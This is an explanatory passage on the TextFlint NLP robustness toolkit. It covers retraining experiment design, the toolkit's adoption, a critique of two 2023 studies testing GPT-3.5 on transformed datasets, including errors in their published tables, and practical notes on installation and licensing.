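$$\hat{h} = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)h'$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the lists of numbers that a middle layer of the network produces for the two examples, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the first. Mixup blends the labels in the same proportion. With mixup, Reich and colleagues' method kept the original score almost unchanged (90.53 to 90.92) and reached 87 to 90 on the challenge set and 67 to 69 on OntoNotes. They didn't try mixup with the TextFlint data, so it is unknown whether it would prevent the losses there.

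### Designing a better retraining experiment

To find out whether retraining has made a model more robust, a user needs to test it on kinds of change that were left out of the training data. For ABSA, a user could train with RevTgt and AddDiff and test on RevNon. But RevTgt and RevNon choose opposite words by the same method, so a few hundred real reviews with mixed opinions would be a stronger test. For NER, training on misspelled names and testing on unfamiliar ones is better than training on Typos and testing on Keyboard, because both introduce misspellings.

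| Test after retraining | What a poor result would mean |
|---|---|
| The original test set | The repair has harmed performance on ordinary text |
| New examples of the transformations used in training | The model hasn't learned even the changes it practised |
| Transformations kept out of training | The improvement doesn't extend to other changes |
| Real examples of the difficult case | The improvement may depend on how the software writes |

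The comparison should include a model trained for the same amount of time on only the original data, since extra training can change the scores even without transformed examples. For aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA), it is also useful to include a model that never receives the aspect. If its score improves as much as the others, the gains on the test don't depend on matching opinions to aspects.

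Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its examples. Three runs are enough to reveal a collapse like MGAN's, while five or more better show the normal spread. If the original model scores between 58 and 66 over five runs and the retrained one between 61 and 67, a gain of 3 points isn't convincing. The user should choose the amount of added data on a separate validation set. Reich and colleagues' TextFlint models did best on the original test with 30 per cent and on OntoNotes with 100 per cent, so picking the best amount after seeing the test scores would overstate the benefit.

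## Later use of TextFlint and its condition today

TextFlint's developers last updated its code repository in September 2022. Six months later, some of the developers and other researchers at Fudan used the toolkit to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

### How widely researchers adopted it

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded the state of TextFlint's repository in March 2025. A month later it did the same for TextAttack, the attack toolkit by Morris and colleagues.

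| | TextFlint, 5 March 2025 | TextAttack, 2 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 643 | 3,113 |
| Forks | 95 | 414 |
| Open issues | 6 | 72 |
| Repository created | March 2021 | October 2019 |
| Last update | 27 September 2022 | 25 July 2024 |
| Licence | GPL-3.0 | MIT |

Stars are bookmarks, and forks are copies that people make to modify or keep the code. TextAttack is older than TextFlint, but it has also gained about three and a half times as many stars per month on average. The index also lists TextAttack under more than 20 headings from lists of recommended tools, many of them about security testing. TextFlint appears in one such list. TextFlint's small number of open issues is weak evidence of quality, since a project with few users also gets few fault reports.

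The best evidence that researchers use TextFlint is a paper that reports scores on text it transformed. Citation counts can overstate use, because researchers also cite tools they only discuss. The researchers who compared validity filters, for example, commented on how TextFlint filters its text but tested other attacks. Reich and colleagues, who worked outside Fudan, did train models on TextFlint's transformations, though they had to write two of the four themselves. Download counts can also mislead, because automated systems may install the same package many times.

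The two studies of OpenAI's models meet that standard, but they aren't independent of TextFlint's developers. Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang co-wrote both studies and the TextFlint papers. Both studies used TextFlint only for English. They included four Chinese datasets but scored the models on the unaltered text, so they provide no evidence about TextFlint's Chinese transformations.

### The two studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

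In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, then the most advanced GPT-3.5 model, and two earlier models. They used 115,715 test examples from 21 datasets, covering nine tasks. (This is a different Chen from the one whose team compared validity filters.)

Most of the models that TextFlint's developers tested in 2021 had been fine-tuned on thousands of examples of the task. The GPT models instead received a prompt, a written instruction followed by the text to judge, and replied in words. Few-shot prompts also included solved examples, usually one or three in this study, while zero-shot prompts had none. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues collected many prompts, kept the three that performed best, and reported their average score and standard deviation, a measure of how much the three scores varied.

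The GPT-3.5 study reports using 66 transformations, but this figure counts a transformation once for each dataset it was applied to. The study's tables contain 40 different transformations, all task-specific, applied to 16 of the 21 datasets. It therefore didn't test how GPT-3.5 handles TextFlint's universal transformations, such as typing errors and scanning errors.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the same datasets to compare six models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 during the study, but the researchers couldn't test it because it wasn't yet available to them through the API.

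The table compares text-davinci-003, given three solved examples, with a fine-tuned BERT model. The scores are exact match for machine reading comprehension (MRC), accuracy for aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA) and natural language inference (NLI), and F1 for named entity recognition (NER).

| Task and dataset | Transformation | text-davinci-003 | Drop in points | Fine-tuned BERT | Drop in points |
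|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRC, SQuAD 1.1 | AddSentDiverse | 77.85 → 57.53 | 20.32 | 79.25 → 27.93 | 51.32 |
| | PerturbAnswer | 77.93 → 74.29 | 3.64 | 79.30 → 62.48 | 16.82 |
| ABSA, restaurants | RevTgt | 92.52 → 70.68 | 21.84 | 90.32 → 64.70 | 25.62 |
| | RevNon | 93.01 → 70.95 | 22.06 | 91.41 → 56.19 | 35.22 |
| | AddDiff | 92.56 → 89.47 | 3.09 | 90.32 → 81.23 | 9.09 |
| NLI, MultiNLI mismatched | AddSent | 73.66 → 37.92 | 35.74 | 84.43 → 55.25 | 29.18 |
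| | NumWord | 74.99 → 41.59 | 33.40 | 82.97 → 46.06 | 36.91 |
| | SwapAnt | 96.34 → 89.61 | 6.73 | 85.10 → 55.69 | 29.41 |
| NER, CoNLL 2003 | CrossCategory | 57.62 → 30.93 | 26.69 | 91.42 → 44.42 | 47.00 |
| | OOV | 57.70 → 56.21 | 1.49 | 91.42 → 68.71 | 22.71 |

The clearest improvement was in reading comprehension. text-davinci-003 lost far fewer points than BERT when AddSentDiverse added a misleading sentence. It also did better than LUKE, a much stronger fine-tuned model, which fell from 90.21 to 52.73 per cent.

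In ABSA, text-davinci-003 was more robust than BERT but was not the best system in the study. A commercial service from Microsoft scored 75.95 per cent on restaurant reviews after RevTgt reversed the opinion about the target. On laptop reviews, text-davinci-003 scored 59.14 per cent on the same test, about 5 points more than the BERT model that takes the aspect as input.

### One answer for every pair

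AddSent's irrelevant remark seems to have made text-davinci-003 give the same answer to almost every NLI pair. The evidence is clearest on SNLI, another large English NLI dataset. Without solved examples, the model averaged 67.16 per cent on the original pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.26 across the three prompts. With the remark added, the average fell to 34.11 per cent and the standard deviation to 0.03. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would get about a third of the pairs right with any of the prompts.

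The model's individual answers would show whether it settled on "contradiction", perhaps because of the word "not" in the remark, or on "neutral".

Ye and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo was less robust to AddSent when given three solved examples. AddSent lowered its accuracy on the matched part of MultiNLI by 10.13 points without examples, from 68.96 to 58.83, and by 26.29 points with them, from 68.98 to 42.69.

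The SwapAnt result is more encouraging. SwapAnt turns entailments into contradictions, so a model that always gives the same answer can't do well on both the original and the changed examples. With three examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 96.34 per cent on the entailments and 89.61 on the contradictions, so it usually handled the antonym correctly. The older text-davinci-001 usually failed to. Given one example on the matched part, it scored 98.16 per cent on the entailments and 4.36 on the contradictions, much like a model that answers "entailment" almost every time.

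Results for semantic matching (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing) need careful reading too. When TextFlint changed a number in sentence pairs from the MRPC dataset, text-davinci-003's accuracy with three examples rose from 67.99 to 97.51 per cent, while the fine-tuned models scored below 2 per cent. The fine-tuned models clearly failed to react to the change. But TextFlint labels every altered pair "different", so a model that tends to answer "different" also scores higher. On all the original MRPC pairs, text-davinci-003 scored only 68.50 per cent, compared with 84.28 for BERT.

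### Small drops from low scores

A small drop doesn't make a model useful if its original score was poor. Unfamiliar names (OOV) lowered text-davinci-003's F1 on CoNLL 2003 by only 1.49 points, but BERT scored 12.5 points higher on the altered text. For relation extraction (finding facts such as who works for whom), text-davinci-003 scored about 22 on the original text, compared with about 70 for the fine-tuned models, and a drop from 22 to 21 gives almost no information about robustness.

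On ACE 2005, another NER dataset, the OOV transformation appeared to help text-davinci-003, whose F1 without solved examples rose from 36.97 to 69.86. Unfamiliar names shouldn't make the task easier, so the gain must have another cause. ACE 2005 labels descriptions and pronouns as well as proper names, and the model may have missed the descriptions and pronouns but recognised the proper names that replaced them.

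### Errors in the published results

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report average drops of "up to 35.74% and 43.59%" for NLI and sentiment analysis. The first figure is the AddSent drop in the table above, measured in percentage points; the relative drop is 49 per cent. They also report a larger NLI drop for text-davinci-003. On SNLI, with three examples, SwapAnt lowered the model's accuracy from 94.65 to 45.41, or 49.24 points.

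No pair of scores in their tables gives a drop of 43.59 points. The closest is 43.65, for RevNon on restaurant reviews when the model was given no solved examples. The 43.59 figure also applies only to opinions about particular aspects. On IMDB film reviews, where the model judged the tone of the whole text, its largest drop was 3.34 points.

The results for the Winograd Schema Challenge contain a more serious error. In this task, a model decides which of two people or things a pronoun refers to, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent. On the SwapGender transformation, Chen and colleagues reported an accuracy of 36.99 per cent for text-davinci-003, and Ye and colleagues reported 63.01 per cent. These two figures add up to 100, as do the other eight pairs of SwapGender scores that the studies share, so one study must have scored the answers against reversed labels.

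The reversed labels are probably in the first study, because its three fine-tuned models also scored below 50 per cent on SwapGender. The best of them fell from 75.10 on the originals to 27.10, well below chance. Chen and colleagues took the low SwapGender scores as evidence that greater capability had made the GPT models less robust. With the labels corrected, text-davinci-003 does better than text-davinci-001, which removes most of the evidence for that conclusion.

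They also concluded that GPT-3.5 is more sensitive to numbers than fine-tuned models, but their NLI results don't show this consistently. With three examples on MultiNLI's matched part, NumWord lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy by 25.10 points, compared with 33.69 for BERT and 42.68 for DeBERTa, a stronger fine-tuned model. Some results on the mismatched part fit the claim better. With one example, text-davinci-003 scored 28.45 per cent there after the NumWord change, while BERT scored 46.06.

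Some scores are in the wrong place:

- In the first study, the fine-tuned models' MRPC scores for NumWord and SwapAnt seem to have changed places. An accuracy of 91.14 per cent is impossible with NumWord's 402 pairs but is exactly 144 correct answers out of SwapAnt's 158. The correction changes little, because these models failed on both altered sets.
- The scores that the first study gives for text-davinci-002 on restaurant reviews with no examples and with one appear in the second study under one and three examples. At least one of the studies has the wrong headings.
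- In the second study, the exact match scores for code-davinci-002 on SQuAD 1.1 with three examples are identical to its F1 scores, including every standard deviation. Ye and colleagues wrote that this model beat the other four by ten to twenty points in that setting, but on F1 it was behind text-davinci-003, at 86.55 against 89.64.

### The prompt is part of the test

A fine-tuned classifier takes a text and returns a label. A prompted model's answer also depends on the wording of the instruction and on the solved examples in the prompt, so its robustness score describes the model and the prompt together.

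AddDiff, which adds opposite opinions about other aspects, shows how large this effect can be. These are text-davinci-003's average scores on the same restaurant reviews, with the standard deviation across the three prompts:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Original | After AddDiff | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.45 ± 0.87 | 55.25 ± 20.03 | 34.20 |
| One | 92.08 ± 0.74 | 78.30 ± 17.09 | 13.78 |
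| Three | 92.56 ± 0.83 | 89.47 ± 7.53 | 3.09 |

Without examples, the three prompts gave almost the same accuracy on the original reviews but very different accuracy on the altered ones. A user who compared them only on ordinary text would have had no reason to prefer one. Calculating the drop in accuracy separately for each prompt would show whether one prompt caused most of the failures.

The names of the labels also affect accuracy. For part-of-speech tagging, the researchers normally replaced abbreviations such as "NN" with descriptive phrases. When they used the original abbreviations in a prompt with one example, text-davinci-003's accuracy on unaltered text rose from about 71 to 89 per cent. The transformations in the same test lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

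Choosing the three best prompts can also exaggerate the drop. If the researchers judged the prompts on the original test examples, they may have picked some that suited those examples by luck. That would make the original score slightly too high without raising the transformed score in the same way. Choosing prompts on separate validation data avoids this.

### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Software has to turn a prompted model's reply into a label, so the model can understand a text and still fail the test. On the IMDB reviews, text-davinci-003 sometimes output "neutral" although the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". This happened more often when it was given more solved examples, and lowered its accuracy from about 92 to 86 per cent.

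Exact match in reading comprehension is especially sensitive to format. If the correct answer is "Shanghai" and the model replies "Fudan University is in Shanghai", exact match is 0 and F1 is one third. Ye and colleagues gave this as the reason for gpt-3.5-turbo's poor results without examples, since a chat model tends to reply in full sentences. The model scored 27.93 per cent on exact match and 55.26 on F1 on the original questions. Giving it three solved examples raised its exact match to 63.63.

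The format also affects comparisons of robustness. AddSentDiverse lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's exact-match score by 15.74 points, or 56 per cent, without examples and by 21.09 points, or 33 per cent, with three examples. The examples therefore seem to reduce robustness if the drop is measured in points, but improve it if the drop is measured as a percentage. The starting score was lower without examples partly because the model replied in full sentences, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the misleading sentence.

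When too many replies were unusable, the researchers printed a dash instead of a score. This happened to gpt-3.5-turbo in part-of-speech tagging with no examples and with one, and to text-davinci-001 in every version of that test on news text. A better report would give the shares of right, wrong and unusable replies for each original and transformed file. If a transformation mainly increases the unusable replies, changing the prompt or the software that reads the replies may fix most of the drop in score.

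### Test data the model may have seen

Researchers fine-tune a model on a known training set, so they can keep the test set separate. But the enormous body of text used to train a large language model may include public test sets such as SQuAD, along with their answers.

Memorized answers could distort a robustness test in either direction. If a model has memorized the original examples but was never trained on the altered ones, its original score is too high and the drop in score overstates its weakness. If it was also trained on altered examples, the drop may be too small. This could happen with TextFlint because the developers offered transformed datasets for download on their website.

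The two studies didn't separate robustness from memory. One of their datasets, HONOR, could have helped because Chen and colleagues had built it themselves, but they didn't transform its Chinese sentences about scheduling.

A user can reduce the problem by writing or collecting a few hundred new examples after the model's training cutoff and transforming those. If performance drops by a similar amount on the new examples and the public ones, memorization probably didn't cause the drop. Transforming a public test set again is less effective, because the model may have memorized the original examples.

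### How far the 2023 comparisons can be trusted

Ye and colleagues concluded that the GPT models' robustness hadn't improved much as OpenAI developed them. This is plausible for some tasks, but their evidence isn't strong enough to rank the models precisely. Because OpenAI limited how fast they could send requests, they tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples per dataset and text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on 1,000. They used the full datasets only for text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo.

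With 100 examples, a score near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 points. The standard deviations in the tables don't include this uncertainty, because they measure only the differences between prompts. For instance, code-davinci-002 scored 100.00 ± 0.00 on the original reviews for RevNon because all three prompts gave perfect results on the same 100 reviews, but its accuracy on similar reviews could still be as low as about 96 per cent.

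The scores come from models that OpenAI released in 2023 or earlier, so they aren't a guide to current ones. Later models may handle the misleading sentences much better, or they may fail in new ways. Researchers still use the general method without TextFlint, for instance in *MERGE*.

TextFlint can generate its test files without a model, so a user can still test a current model through a service that returns only text, as long as they use the same prompt template for the original and altered examples. The attacks won't run this way because they need prediction scores.

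### Installing TextFlint today

It is worth trying TextFlint on a small example before planning an evaluation around it. The download page for version 0.0.4 lists Python 3.7 or later as a requirement, but the package may not work with Python versions released since. Python 3.9 is the safest starting point because the developers built the package with it. That version no longer receives security fixes, which is a good reason to keep the installation in an isolated environment, away from other software and private data.

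TextFlint may install correctly and still fail later. Its installation file is only 280 kilobytes, too small to contain the GloVe embeddings or the language models that some transformations use, so these have to come from other sources when the user runs those transformations. Packages that TextFlint depends on, such as TextAttack and Hugging Face's libraries, may also have changed in ways that break it.

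A quick check takes three steps:

1. Run Keyboard on the two film sentences from the download page. It should produce a pair of files with two examples each.
2. Run each transformation needed for the evaluation on ten examples. Keyboard's success doesn't show that MLMSuggestion can find its language model or that AddSentDiverse can find CoreNLP.
3. Save the generated files and a list of the installed package versions. The evaluation can then continue even if a download disappears.

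The repository may contain newer code than the package, since its introductory page mentions 13 tasks and the download page mentions 12. The extra task may be the Winograd Schema Challenge. The two GPT studies used five transformations for it that are missing from both the download page's catalogue and the documentation's list of modules. Someone who installs version 0.0.4 may therefore be unable to repeat that part of the studies.

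The same introductory page links to a website with published results and transformed datasets, and to an online demo for trying single transformations. Both depend on the developers keeping a server running, so it is safer to download any needed data at the start of a project. GitLink, a Chinese code-sharing site, hosts a copy of TextFlint that can be used if the main repository becomes unavailable.

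### What the licence allows

TextFlint's GPL-3.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the software, including commercially. A company can test its own models with TextFlint without publishing anything. But if it distributes a program that includes TextFlint's code, it has to offer that program's source code under the same licence. TextAttack's MIT licence has no such condition, so TextAttack is easier to build into a commercial product.

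The software licence doesn't cover the datasets. ACE 2005 and OntoNotes, for instance, come from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which sets its own terms. A transformed copy of a dataset still contains most of the original text, so a user should check those terms before sharing it.

### Who should still use it

TextFlint remains a reasonable choice for repeating or extending the 2021 or 2023 experiments, since a different tool would produce different altered text. It also suits anyone maintaining a fine-tuned English classifier who needs a few targeted tests quickly. Its ready-made transformations for Chinese word segmentation save work, because their rules depend on details of Chinese that general tools don't account for.

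TextFlint is a poor choice for a company that needs automatic tests to run for years without repairs, unless it is willing to maintain the code itself. TextFlint is also of little use for open-ended tasks such as summarising or conversation, because its tasks all have fixed answers. For adversarial attacks, using TextAttack directly avoids one layer of old software, although TextAttack's last recorded update was in July 2024.

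If the full toolkit fails, parts of it may still be useful. TextFlint's documentation has separate tutorials for running one built-in transformation and for writing a new one, and each task's code is in its own module. A programmer could extract the rules for SwapName or the templates for Overlap without repairing the report generator. Simple transformations are also easy to rewrite from their descriptions. AddDiff, for example, needs only a list of aspects with opposite opinions and a rule for joining them to a review.

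Any replacement should also save paired files as TextFlint does, which takes only a short script.
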